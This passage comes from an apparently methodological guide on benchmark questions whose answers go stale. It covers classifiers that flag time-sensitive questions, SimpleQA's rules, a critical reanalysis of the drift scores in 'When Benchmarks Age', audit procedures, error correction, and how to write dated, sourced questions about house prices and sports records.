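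Piryani and colleagues also tested six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters as classifiers, giving them only the question. The best, Gemma 3 27B with worked examples, chose the same class as the dataset 52% of the time and came within one class 79% of the time. Most results for choosing the same class were between 24% and 52%, and a few were lower, including 16% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. These scores may understate how well the models did, because they measure agreement with Llama's labels, and the students would have changed about a quarter of those. All six models are well behind current ones.

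The models were especially weak when the rate at which an answer changes varied. In one test, Gemma was given the same question with two descriptions of the situation, each calling for a different class, and got both right in at most 15% of cases. A benchmark author should not expect such a model to work out that a top scorer's total changes weekly in October but not at all in July.

### The running examples under both schemes

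The table applies the two written schemes to the house price and goal questions. The labels follow from the schemes' definitions, and neither tool was run to produce them.

| Question | Evergreen or mutable | Time until the answer changes | Does the rate vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the median house price in Leeds? | Mutable | Within a year, for a yearly statistic | No |
| How many goals does the league's top scorer have? | Mutable | Within a week during the season, a few months in summer | Yes |
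| What was the median house price in Leeds in 2024? | Evergreen | Never, apart from revisions | No |
| How many goals did the league's top scorer get in the 2023–24 season? | Evergreen | Never | No |
| How many goals did the league's top scorer get last season? | Mutable | Within a year | No |
| What is the most goals any player has scored in one season of the league? | Evergreen if the record is over 20 to 30 years old, otherwise mutable | After many years | Possibly, if a player is close to the record |

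The yes-or-no scheme is enough for deciding which questions to remove. The finer classes are more useful to someone who wants to keep the changing questions, because they suggest how often to check each answer. But whoever writes a house price question usually knows the publication schedule already, and a date from the statistical office's calendar is more reliable than a model's guess.

Neither scheme has a good place for official revisions, because both treat the answer to the dated Leeds question as fixed.

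A question about a standing record is the hardest to label. With 12 classes, it can be labelled "after many years" instead of "never", so an author can pick out such questions for an occasional check. If there are only two classes, the label depends on the record's age, which is a weak predictor of whether somebody will break it.

### Typical mistakes

Pletenev and colleagues found that, on their test questions, EG-E5 marked stable questions as changing about twice as often as it marked changing questions as stable. For someone who wants a clean answer key, the first error is safer because it only removes a good question, while the second leaves a possible error in the key.

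Some of the false alarms were questions about a recent year:

- "What is the subsistence minimum set in Russia in 2024?"
- "Who is in first place on the Forbes list in 2024?"
- "Who was recognized as the best actor in 2024?"

Like the dated Leeds question, the subsistence minimum question has a yearly figure for a stated year as its answer. A careful author would write it this way to keep the answer key from going out of date. Pletenev and colleagues suggest that the classifier makes this mistake because it has no information about the current date and so can't determine that 2024 is over. An author who removed every question it flagged from a benchmark of yearly figures could lose some of the best ones.

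Superlatives caused mistakes in both directions. The classifier labeled "What is the most popular social network in the world?" as permanent and "How long did the shortest war in history last?" as changing. It also labeled "How many works has Stephen King written?" as permanent, although King is alive and still publishing. A classifier given only the question can't check whether a person is alive, and the correct label for such questions changes when the person dies.

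### Checking a sample by hand

The manual check has to include questions the classifier passed as well as those it flagged. The flagged questions show only how many good questions the filter would remove, not how many changing answers it would leave in the answer key.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions, 150 are time-sensitive. A classifier flags 135 of these and wrongly flags 50 others, so it passes 815 questions, including 15 time-sensitive ones it missed. A random sample of 100 passed questions would contain about two of the missed ones on average, but about one time in seven it would contain none. If a sample of 100 contains none, the true share of time-sensitive questions among those passed could still be as high as about 3%.

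Adding a targeted check to the random sample is more efficient, because the known errors cluster around certain words that a simple text search can find. An author could read every passed question that contains "most", "highest", "largest", "first" or "record", and every flagged question that contains a year. This covers both records that the classifier passed as permanent and dated questions that it flagged because of the year. For a benchmark of a few thousand questions, the check might take an afternoon.

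The results of such checks depend on the classifier and the questions. In a human check, the classifier in Jiang and colleagues' audit found every time-sensitive question and was 90% accurate overall, so all its errors there were questions wrongly flagged as time-sensitive. Pletenev and colleagues write that EG-E5 removes the need for manual annotation, but the errors they list are a good reason to keep some.

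### Removing, tagging or keeping

Researchers were removing such questions by hand before these classifiers existed. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) compared ways of grading answers, after first removing questions whose answers change or whose stored answers were plainly wrong. Their Natural Questions set fell by 16%, from 3,610 questions to 3,020, and their TriviaQA set by 3%, from 2,000 to 1,938. They did not report how many questions they removed for each reason.

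EG-E5 gives similar figures. It marked 18% of Natural Questions and 6% of TriviaQA as mutable, and an average of about 10% across six benchmarks. Zhang and Choi's annotators put the share in Natural Questions at around 15%. The three teams used different samples and rules, so some of the agreement may be coincidence, but an author who filters Natural Questions will probably lose roughly a sixth of it.

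Removing mutable questions may barely change a single model's score. Pletenev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B without giving it any documents. On Natural Questions, it answered 39.9% of the evergreen questions and 34.4% of the mutable ones correctly. Mutable questions make up 18% of the set, so removing them would raise the model's score by about one percentage point. On TriviaQA, the gain would be about half a point. The lower accuracy on mutable questions could come from outdated answer keys, gaps in the model's knowledge, or both.

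Filtering can still be useful when it barely changes one model's score, because outdated answer keys can put two models in the wrong order. An author should compare model rankings as well as average scores before and after filtering.

Tagging time-sensitive questions keeps more information than removing them. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for MMLU questions that do and do not depend on knowledge of a particular culture. A benchmark's author could likewise report one score for stable questions and another for time-sensitive ones. The stable score would stay comparable from year to year, and readers would know that the other score depends on when somebody last checked the answer key.

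For a benchmark of yearly figures, the choice mostly follows from the kind of question:

- **Keep** dated questions about finished periods, including those that a classifier flagged by mistake.
- **Remove** undated and relative questions if nobody is going to update their answers and the author doesn't want to reword them.
- **Tag** standing records, and any undated questions that somebody has agreed to maintain.

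### Filtering while writing: SimpleQA

Someone building a new benchmark can exclude questions with changing answers from the start. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, did this for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. One of the rules for question writers was that the answers should not change over time.

The writers often had to make a question more specific to meet this rule. The answer to "Who is Meredith's partner in Grey's Anatomy" could change with each series, so the acceptable version adds "in Season 13". Wei and colleagues did not let writers add "as of 2023" instead, because they thought it would make the questions contrived. Every question also had to be answerable by 31 December 2023.

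While the writers worked, ChatGPT flagged questions whose answers could change so that the writers could revise them. A second person then answered each question without seeing the writer's answer and said whether the answer would stay the same over time. Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed or if the second person said the answer could change.

The rule works well for the running examples that have a natural date. "What was the median house price in Leeds in 2022?" would be acceptable, as would a question about the top scorer's total in the 2021–22 season, but the undated versions would not. Questions about standing records are harder to write under the rule, because the obvious way to keep the answer from changing is to add "as of 2023". The question writer would have to ask about the event instead, for example how many goals a named player scored in their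 record-setting season.

A third person later answered 1,000 of the questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) estimates from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. The most common faults were ambiguous questions, sources that contradicted each other and questions with more than one right answer. Changed answers were not among these, but the check took place before the benchmark's release, when few answers would have had time to change. It therefore can't show how well the rule has held up since, and repeating the check now would test that better.

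### What filtering costs

The main reasons to filter are practical. A benchmark whose answers stay the same needs no regular maintenance, and its scores can be compared across years. Pletenev and colleagues note that the main alternative, a live benchmark with regularly updated answers, is expensive to maintain. Many benchmarks have no budget or staff for updates after release, and for them a filtered set is much better than an answer key that nobody corrects.

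A filtered benchmark can't show whether a model has current information, however, because the filter removes the undated questions that test this directly. Someone building an assistant that answers questions about house prices needs to know whether it gives this year's figure or an old one. Dated questions about recent years can show whether the model learned the new figure, but not whether it would give that figure to a user who didn't mention a year. Models often give the old answer in that situation.

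Filtering may also push a benchmark towards obscure facts. SimpleQA includes questions about the day Carrie Underwood's album "Cry Pretty" was certified Gold and about whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. About a third of its answers are dates, while only 15% are numbers. SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned selection of 1,000 of these questions. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, describes it as "often requiring tail knowledge", meaning facts that few texts mention.

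This is probably due more to the difficulty requirement than to the rule about unchanging answers. Wei and colleagues let writers keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, which favours obscure facts whether or not they change. A filter for unchanging answers can still let through well-known facts, such as the population of France in 2020 or the winner of the 2022 World Cup. But such facts are easy for strong models, so an author who wants both stable answers and a hard test will tend to end up with trivia.

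Filtering also makes scores less precise, though this is a smaller problem. Removing 18% of a benchmark's questions widens the margin of error on its score by about 10%, which matters when the leading models' scores are close together. An author can avoid this by replacing the removed questions with questions that specify a date.

Filtering also doesn't put models with different knowledge cutoffs on equal terms, because questions that specify a recent year have unchanging answers and so aren't filtered out. SimpleQA limits this problem by excluding anything that became known after 2023. As a result, a model with a cutoff of early 2024 could get the same score as one with a cutoff of June 2026, even though only the later model has any information about the two years in between.

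## Measuring how much of a benchmark is stale

A classifier can pick out the questions whose answers may change, but somebody still has to check how many of those answers have. Jiang and colleagues did this for five benchmarks and eight models in *When Benchmarks Age*. They released the paper in October 2025, revised it in January 2026 and published it that March in the proceedings of EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. Their measures are useful to anyone who maintains a benchmark, but some of their numbers are much less reliable, and two of the five main ones contradict other tables in the January revision.

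### How the audit worked

The five benchmarks are TriviaQA, Natural Questions, TruthfulQA, SelfAware and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that each come with a short passage. Jiang and colleagues audited 25,705 questions from these benchmarks:

1. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, classified every question three times as time-sensitive or not, and the majority label counted. This left 1,935 questions.
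2. A search program looked up the current answer to each of them on 18 and 19 July 2025.
3. Eight models answered the same questions without web access.
4. A language model compared the stored answer, the web answer and each reply in pairs and decided whether they stated the same fact.

In the human check of these labels, about one in six questions marked time-sensitive had a settled answer. Such questions make a benchmark look less stale than it is, because they increase the number of time-sensitive questions without adding stale answers.

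The search program tried Wikipedia first, and GPT-4o-mini extracted the answer from the results. This worked for only 22.3% of the questions. For the rest, the program split each question into two to four smaller ones and searched Google for each. Qwen2.5-14B then decided whether the evidence was enough or the program should search again, up to 15 attempts.

Three people checked a sample of the matching decisions and found 97% of them correct. The matching prompt allowed for synonyms, abbreviations and different date formats, but it gave no rule for rounded numbers. A benchmark of yearly figures needs such a rule, because without one it is unclear whether "about £240,000" should count as a match for £238,500.

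### Three measures

Each measure is a share of the time-sensitive questions only. If N is the number of those questions, then:

- drift score = (questions where the key differs from the current answer) ÷ N
- misleading rate = (questions where the reply matches the current answer but not the key) ÷ N
- temporal alignment gap = (replies that match the current answer − replies that match the key) ÷ N

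The drift score describes the benchmark and is the same for every model. The other two describe how one model does on that benchmark.

When the key is still correct, a reply matches both the key and the current answer or neither, so only questions with stale keys affect the gap. The gap equals the misleading rate minus the share of replies that match only the stale key. In the Leeds example, where the stored price is £230,000 and the current one is £240,000, a reply of £240,000 raises the gap, £230,000 lowers it and £310,000 leaves it unchanged.

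The gap can be zero even when many answers are scored wrongly. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B matched the current answers and the stored answers equally often, so its gap was zero. But its misleading rate of 11.16% means it lost a point on 28 of the 251 time-sensitive questions for giving the current answer. It must also have gained 28 points for giving stale answers. An auditor should therefore publish both the gap and the misleading rate.

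### The published results

The table gives the drift scores and misleading rates as Jiang and colleagues published them. Two of the drift scores, those for BoolQ and Natural Questions, conflict with the rest of the paper.

| | TriviaQA (2017) | BoolQ (2019) | Natural Questions (2019) | TruthfulQA (2022) | SelfAware (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drift score** | 37.05% | 63.78% | 24.19% | 36.88% | 28.26% |
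| **Misleading rate** | | | | | |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.74% | 9.11% | 10.28% | 11.25% | 15.22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.16% | 8.22% | 10.28% | 8.13% | 19.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.35% | 7.56% | 11.40% | 9.38% | 14.49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.16% | 8.67% | 9.52% | 10.63% | 10.51% |
| Ministral-8B | 18.33% | 16.67% | 14.04% | 14.38% | 15.22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.92% | 17.11% | 24.06% | 23.13% | 22.10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.76% | 14.44% | 12.41% | 19.38% | 16.67% |
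| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.55% | 16.00% | 16.04% | 16.88% | 22.46% |

A high misleading rate partly reflects good knowledge, because a model loses points this way only when it gives current answers. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five benchmarks and matched the current answers most often on all five. All the models date from 2023 or 2024 and most are small, so newer models would probably have higher misleading rates on the same answer keys.

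The temporal alignment gap was positive in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models' answers mostly match current facts better than they match the benchmarks' answer keys. All 11 negative gaps belong to Llama models, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on which models an auditor tests.

The results also call for caution because GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B helped produce the web answers and were among the models tested. They may have done well because they had more recent information. But a model that extracts an answer from a web page can also fill gaps from its own memory, and it would then tend to agree with itself in the test. An auditor can avoid this problem by searching with a model that is not being tested.

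### Outdated passages

Jiang and colleagues ran BoolQ, originally a reading comprehension test, with and without its passages. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of 2.67%, so it agreed slightly more with current facts than with the key. With the passage, its gap was −12.22%. GPT-4o-mini went from 4.44% to −14.89% and Ministral-8B from 4.89% to −15.78%. Of the eight models, only Llama-2-7B had nearly the same gap both times.

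The models probably followed the passage even when they would otherwise have given the current answer. The size of the effect is uncertain, because wrong web answers would produce the same pattern. If the key was right and the search returned a wrong answer, the calculation would count a model's switch to the correct answer after reading the passage as a move towards outdated information.

A drift score compares the answer key only with today's answer, so it also counts answers that were wrong from the start as stale. BoolQ, for example, asks whether people have to pay to use the ITV Hub, a British streaming service, and the stored answer is yes. Jiang and colleagues call this outdated because viewers can now watch free with advertisements or pay to avoid them. But the passage they quote describes ITV Hub+, a paid version without advertisements, so viewers seem to have had much the same choice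 when the passage was written, and the stored answer may never have been right.

Newer evidence supports the main point about passages. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform rules where official sources show that the correct answer later changed. Without a document, GPT-5.5 correctly answered at least 92% of the questions it was given, but it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when shown a single outdated document. Among older model families, Llama abandoned 30% of its correct answers and Qwen 37% when given an outdated document. When the prompt also told them to follow the document, these shares rose to 66% and 75%.

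If a benchmark's questions come with passages, the passages need to be updated along with the answer key. If only the key changes, a model that reads the old passage correctly will be marked wrong.

### Two drift scores that cannot be right

BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a drift score of 63.78% would mean that reversing the answer to every time-sensitive question would make the answer key more accurate. The paper's other tables rule this out.

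BoolQ has 450 time-sensitive questions. Converted from percentages to counts, the figures for GPT-4o-mini are:

| GPT-4o-mini's reply on BoolQ | Questions | Share of 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the current answer | 350 | 77.78% |
| Matches the current answer but not the key | 77 | 17.11% |
| Matches both, by subtraction | 273 | 60.67% |
| Matches the key | 330 | 73.33% |
| Matches the key but not the current answer, by subtraction | 57 | 12.67% |

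For 273 questions, the reply matches both the key and the current answer, so the two agree and at most 177 keys (39.33%) can be stale. For another 77 + 57 = 134 questions, the reply matches only one of them, so the two must differ and at least 134 keys (29.8%) are stale. The drift score for BoolQ should lie between about 30% and 39%.

The same calculation with the other models' figures gives looser upper limits, the highest being 59.3%, from Llama-2-7B. All eight models' results are therefore inconsistent with 63.78%.

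By contrast, the published drift score for Natural Questions, 24.19%, is too low. GPT-4o-mini's misleading rate there is 24.06%, meaning that it matched the current answer but not the key on 192 of the 798 time-sensitive questions. If the drift score were right, the model would have given the current answer to nearly every question with a stale key, although it matched the current answer on only 37% of the time-sensitive questions overall. It also matched the key but not the current answer on another 88 questions, so at least 280 keys are stale, or 35.1%.

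A copying mistake may explain both errors. The published drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions match, to two decimal places, the shares of current answers that Qwen2.5-14B gave on those benchmarks. The BoolQ figure seems to belong to the model, because subtracting the model's agreement with the answer key from it gives 4.67%, the gap that Jiang and colleagues report for the model elsewhere. The drift scores are therefore more likely to be wrong, but the paper contains no correction to confirm this.

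These limits assume that the matching was consistent. A model that compares answers in pairs could decide that a reply matches both the key and the web answer, but that the key and the web answer differ. The matching was 97% accurate, so this probably happened in some cases. Such inconsistency could explain the small discrepancy for SelfAware, where the published score implies 78 stale keys and GPT-4o-mini's results imply at least 81. It is a poor explanation for BoolQ, where the published score exceeds the upper limit by 110 questions out of 450.

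With these corrections, BoolQ no longer stands out, the differences between benchmarks are much smaller, and drift is only weakly related to age. Jiang and colleagues describe BoolQ as a relatively old benchmark with the highest drift and point to SelfAware as a newer one with less. SelfAware is also a poor test of the effect of age, because it takes questions from older datasets, including TriviaQA.

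### How reliable the web answers were

The drift scores also depend on whether the search found the right answers. Human reviewers checked 105 of the answers it found and accepted 94, or 89.52%. With a sample of that size, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 82% to 94%. The reviewers agreed with one another only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.58).

It is also unclear what the reviewers checked. Jiang and colleagues write in the main text that the reviewers judged whether each answer reflected the evidence the search had found, but in the appendix they write that the reviewers judged whether it was factually correct. An answer copied faithfully from an outdated web page would pass the first check but fail the second.

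The search program could stop at old information because Qwen2.5-14B was instructed to accept evidence that gave a reasonable answer even if it was "not the most recent", and to reject old evidence only if it was "outdated by more than a decade without mention". Under that rule, a Leeds house price from 2017 would have been acceptable in July 2025. The rule may do little harm for a question about a country's longest river, but it is unsuitable for yearly figures.

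Search errors can lower the drift score, when the search returns the same outdated figure as the key, or raise it, when the search returns a wrong figure and the key is right. At an error rate of 10.5%, even a benchmark with no stale answers could have a drift score of about 10%. For TriviaQA, which has a published score of 37.05%, the true value could be anywhere from about 27% to 48%, depending on which kind of error was more common.

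The evidence still indicates that a substantial share of the time-sensitive answers in these benchmarks, probably around a third, had changed or were otherwise wrong by July 2025. It does not justify ranking the five benchmarks by staleness or reporting figures to two decimal places.

### A third of what?

The paper's public reviews include a dispute about how much this matters. In November 2025, an anonymous reviewer pointed out that the drift score leaves out questions whose answers cannot change. The reviewer multiplied each drift score by the benchmark's share of time-sensitive questions to find how much of the whole answer key was stale.

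The right-hand column of the table shows the results of the consistency test from the BoolQ example for all five benchmarks, using whichever models give the tightest limits.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Stale share of all questions, by the reviewer's calculation | Range consistent with the models' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 251 of 11,313 (2.22%) | 0.82% | 0.7–1.5% |
| Natural Questions | 798 of 7,830 (10.19%) | 2.46% | 3.6–8.9% |
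| SelfAware | 276 of 2,475 (11.15%) | 3.15% | 3.3–9.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 160 of 817 (19.58%) | 7.22% | 6.5–14.1% |
| BoolQ | 450 of 3,270 (13.76%) | 8.77% | 4.1–5.4% |

The models matched few of the answers, so most of the upper limits are loose and should not be read as estimates. The reviewer's general point still holds after the corrections, since only a few per cent of the whole answer key appears to be stale in most of these benchmarks. The reviewer also said that the effect on any one model's score would be smaller still, and asked for a comparison with ordinary sampling error.

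Jiang and colleagues called the reviewer's number "a misleading proxy" for three reasons. First, their measures concern only the time-sensitive questions, so they consider the whole benchmark the wrong denominator. Second, models regularly lose points for correct answers to those questions. Third, the count of time-sensitive questions leaves out other questions whose passages are outdated, as in BoolQ.

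The first reason does not answer the reviewer. As the reviewer explains, a model loses a point unfairly only if the question is time-sensitive, the answer key is stale and the model gives the current answer. Each condition excludes some questions, so the share of unfairly lost points must be smaller than the share of stale keys. The point about passages is better, but it comes without a count of the extra questions.

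The two sides of the dispute are mostly answering different questions, and each used a suitable denominator for its own. Readers can easily confuse the two. Another reviewer wrote that up to 63.8% of the benchmarks' content was outdated, but that figure referred only to the time-sensitive questions in BoolQ and was also wrong.

Benchmark maintainers need the drift score, because it shows how many of the changeable answers need work, while anyone checking whether a published key is broadly sound needs the stale share of all questions. The two numbers are the same for a benchmark made up entirely of undated questions about house prices and populations. The reviewer's reassuring percentages do not apply to such a benchmark, because they come from benchmarks that mostly ask about settled facts.

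For comparing models, the paper also calculates how much a model's overall score would change if current answers replaced the stored ones. It multiplies the model's temporal alignment gap by the share of time-sensitive questions. GPT-4o-mini's score would rise by 0.2 percentage points on TriviaQA, 0.6 on BoolQ, 1.3 on Natural Questions, 1.7 on SelfAware and 3.1 on TruthfulQA. Llama-3-8B's TruthfulQA score would fall by 1.5 points, so the difference between the two models' scores on that benchmark would change by about 4.5 points.

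For comparison, a score near 50% on TruthfulQA's 817 questions has a sampling margin of about 3.4 points either way. Stale answers can therefore shift a score by as much as the random error that researchers are used to reporting. The shift is also harder to notice, because everyone who uses the benchmark has the same stale answers, so repeating the test will not reveal them.

Jiang and colleagues also calculate an adjusted score from the misleading rate alone. This adjustment restores the points a model lost for current answers but keeps the points it gained for stale ones, so it can never lower the score. The adjustment based on the gap is fairer.

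### Auditing a benchmark

The following procedure keeps the useful parts of their method and avoids the problems described above.

1. **Set the date and the matching rules.** Choose one audit date. Decide in advance how much rounding to allow and which release of each statistic counts as current.
2. **Select the questions.** Mark the time-sensitive questions and record how many questions the whole benchmark has. If there are thousands of time-sensitive ones, take a random sample. A sample of 400 measures the drift score to within about five percentage points.
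3. **Look up the current answers without showing the stored ones.** Somebody who has seen the key may stop searching as soon as a page agrees with it. Record the source and the period each figure covers, and reject any figure that a later release has replaced.
4. **Compare the two answers.** A short program can compare numbers. For names and phrases, use a model that is not among those being tested.
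5. **Check the results by hand.** Check every mismatch and a random sample of the matches. Sort the mismatches into stale keys, keys that were always wrong, search errors and unclear questions.
6. **Count each model's replies in four groups.** A reply can match both answers, only the current one, only the key or neither. All three measures follow from these counts, and a drift score that conflicts with them shows up immediately.
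7. **Report the counts with the audit date.** Give the number of stale keys, the number of time-sensitive questions and the number of all questions, so that readers can use whichever denominator they need.

A model that searches for answers needs to be told clearly which period each page covers. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document with a current date either before or after the document stopped being valid. The date alone changed the answers only modestly, but a large Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases once the prompt stated when the old information had stopped applying. An instruction to "find the latest figure" is therefore weaker than one that names the statistical release to look for.

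An auditor can often check yearly figures without web search, since one table from a statistical office may contain the current median house price for every city in the benchmark. Search is more useful for scattered facts, such as a football club's manager or the holder of an obscure record.

### What an audit costs

Jiang and colleagues gave the cost of their method for Natural Questions after a reviewer asked whether ordinary maintainers could afford it. Looking up 798 answers cost $49.53, or about six cents each, with $48.50 going to search fees and $1.03 to answer extraction with GPT-4o-mini. The total leaves out the computer that ran Qwen2.5-14B and the time of the people who checked the results.

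A new auditor cannot copy their setup exactly, because Google no longer accepts new customers for its *Custom Search JSON API*, the service they used for most searches, and will close it on 1 January 2027. Its documentation gives a price of $5 per 1,000 queries. Other search services may cost more or less, but at around six cents a question, the price would have to rise a great deal before search became the main expense.

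Human checking is likely to take more work. An auditor who spends three minutes on each of 240 answers needs 12 hours. That is modest for a benchmark that others will use for years, and much of the checking would be needed anyway to correct the answer key.

### Allowing for search errors

The simplest way to correct for search errors is to use the hand checks directly. As an invented example, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 400 are time-sensitive, and the search finds a mismatch for 140 of those 400. The uncorrected drift score is 140/400, or 35%.

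The auditor checks all 140 mismatches and finds that 110 keys are stale. The auditor also checks 100 of the 260 questions where the search agreed with the key, and finds four stale keys that the search missed. This suggests about ten among all 260. The corrected total is 120 stale keys, which gives a drift score of 30% and a stale share of 12% for the whole benchmark. Allowing for sampling error in the 100 questions, the drift score could be between about 29% and 34%.

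Sometimes an auditor cannot check every mismatch, for example when running the same search on a second, much larger benchmark. There is an older formula for this situation, devised by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to models that grade replies, and it works in the same way for a search that flags stale keys:

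true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of stale keys that the search flags, and specificity is the share of sound keys that it leaves alone. In the example, the search flagged 110 of about 120 stale keys, a sensitivity of 0.92, and left alone about 250 of 280 sound keys, a specificity of 0.89. If it flagged 20% of the time-sensitive questions in the second benchmark, the corrected drift score would be about 11%. False alarms matter most when few keys are stale, because there are more sound keys for the search to flag by mistake.

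The 89.52% accuracy of the web answers in *When Benchmarks Age* is not enough for this correction, because it combines both kinds of error in one number and the formula requires them separately.

The formula also assumes that the search makes each kind of error equally often on both benchmarks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests a similar assumption by using one set of error rates to correct the scores of two models whose answers were not equally easy to grade. On biology questions, the correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Any difference in the error rates has a larger effect when the formula's denominator is small. The denominator is 0.81 in the house price example, but for one grader in Fiedler's biology test it was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's.

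A search that reliably finds the names of office holders may often return last year's house prices, so an auditor should measure error rates separately for each kind of question. If the formula's denominator is close to zero for one kind, the search results provide little information about those keys, and the auditor should look up a random sample by hand instead.

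## Writing a question with a date, a source and a data version

Even with a year, a question such as "What was the median house price in 2024?" may have several correct answers, because publishers count different homes, define a sale differently and revise their figures. To have one lasting answer, such a question must specify the year, place, type of sale, statistic (mean or median), publisher, data version, unit and rounding.

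### Several house prices for one year

At least two organisations publish a median house price for the United States. On 24 January 2025, the National Association of Realtors (2025) reported a 2024 median of $407,500 for existing homes. On 27 January, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly New Residential Sales, December 2024* (2025) gave $420,100 for new houses.

The figures differ in more than the age of the homes. The Realtors' figure includes flats and townhouses, while the Census Bureau's covers only single-family houses. The Realtors count a sale when it closes, but the Census Bureau counts it when the buyer signs an agreement or pays a deposit. If a buyer signs in December 2024 and completes the purchase in January 2025, the Census Bureau counts the sale in 2024 and the Realtors count it in 2025.

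The next table shows different answers to "What was the US house price in 2024?" The figures are later versions, from a May 2026 table by the National Association of Realtors (2026) and from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly New Residential Sales, December 2025* (2026).

| Homes sold in 2024 | Statistic | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Existing homes, all types | Median | $407,600 |
| Existing single-family homes | Median | $412,500 |
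| Existing condos and co-ops (flats) | Median | $361,200 |
| New single-family houses | Median | $420,300 |
| New single-family houses | Mean | $514,500 |

The mean price of new houses is 22% above the median because a fairly small number of expensive houses raises it. An author should therefore avoid the word "average", which readers can take to mean either. Existing homes make up more than 90% of US sales, so the Realtors' figure is the more natural answer to a question that says only "homes".

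### How much the figures change after publication

The U.S. Census Bureau has revised its 2024 new-home prices at least twice. The table compares the January 2025 release with *Monthly New Residential Sales, February 2025* (2025) and the February 2026 release.

| New houses | 27 January 2025 | 25 March 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median price, all of 2024 | $420,100 | $421,000 | $420,300 |
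| Mean price, all of 2024 | $512,200 | $513,600 | $514,500 |
| Median price, December 2024 | $427,000 | $416,900 | $423,000 |
| Number sold in 2024 | 683,000 | 686,000 | 686,000 |

The yearly median never moved by more than about 0.2%, while the December median fell by 2.4% within two months and later regained more than half of the loss. Yearly figures are therefore safer for a benchmark. The Realtors' yearly median was even steadier, changing by only $100 between January 2025 and May 2026.

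Some revisions go back much further. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly New Residential Sales, April 2026* (2026) revised the seasonally adjusted numbers of houses sold and for sale back to January 2021. The revision didn't affect prices, but an author with questions about monthly sales would have had to recheck five years of answers.

Both Census medians are also estimates from a sample. The relative standard error of the 2024 median is 4%, or about $17,000, far larger than any of the revisions to it. Nobody can say for certain that the true median was $420,300, so the question should begin "According to the U.S. Census Bureau" and ask for the published figure.

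A web link is a poor record of which version of the data an author used. For example, FRED's *Median Sales Price of Existing Homes*, a page in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's public database, carries the Realtors' monthly figures only from October 2025 to October 2026, so nobody can use it to check a 2024 answer. Even the date of a release can be too vague. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Residential Sales* page, the Excel tables posted at 10:00 on 20 February 2026 contained wrong year-to-year percentage changes until the Bureau replaced them at 16:35, though the PDF was correct all day. An author should save the file and record the date and time they downloaded it.

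### Rewriting the house price question

Each row of this table removes one source of doubt from the question above it.

| Question | What is still open |
|---|---|
| What is the median house price? | Place and period |
| What was the median house price in the United States in 2024? | New or existing homes |
| What was the median sales price of new single-family houses sold in the United States in 2024? | Publisher and rounding |
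| According to the U.S. Census Bureau, what was the median sales price of new single-family houses sold in the United States in 2024, to the nearest thousand dollars? | Data version: $420,000 or $421,000 |
| The same question, ending "Use the release of 20 February 2026." | Nothing: $420,000 |

The last version is the most exact but not always the best. People rarely ask for a figure from a particular release, and a model may have learned the figure without learning which release it came from. A release date also sounds even more contrived than "as of 2023", which SimpleQA did not allow in its questions.

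For most yearly figures, it is better to use the fourth wording, store the data version in the question's record, and accept answers within a small range that covers the revisions. If the revisions are too large for such a range, as with the December median, the question itself should state the version.

Coarser rounding would not solve the problem, because a model could still be marked correct for giving the wrong year's figure. For example, the Realtors' medians for 2024 and 2025 ($407,600 and $414,300) both round to $410,000 at the nearest $10,000.

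The Leeds question also needs more detail. Its author would have to choose between new and existing homes, name the statistical office, and say whether "Leeds" means the council area or only the built-up city.

### Rewriting the goal question

The question "How many goals did the league's top scorer get in the 2023–24 season?" specifies the season but not which matches count. If the top scorer got 24 goals in ordinary league matches, two in the play-offs and five in cup matches, the answer could be 24, 26 or 31. If the question named the player instead of the league, 31 would be the most natural answer.

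A full version would be "How many goals did the top scorer of [league] get in the 2023–24 regular season, not counting play-offs, according to the league's final table?" The word "final" matters because leagues sometimes reassign a goal after a match, for example by ruling that a defender scored it. The question writer should consult the table some weeks after the last match, to allow for such decisions, and record the table's date.

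A good example from *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), the cleaned version of SimpleQA, is the question of how many games the basketball player Matija Radović appeared in for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season. The answer is 25. The season is over, the team is clear, and "appeared" rules out games he spent on the bench. The question doesn't specify a publisher, so it relies on the sources agreeing.

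### Records that change without a new game

A sports body can also change old results. In May 2024 Major League Baseball added statistics from the Negro Leagues, the leagues for Black players during segregation, to its official records for 1920 to 1948. Josh Gibson's .372 replaced Ty Cobb's .367 as the highest career batting average. Gibson's .466 in 1943 also became the best average for a single season, ahead of Hugh Duffy's .440 in 1894.

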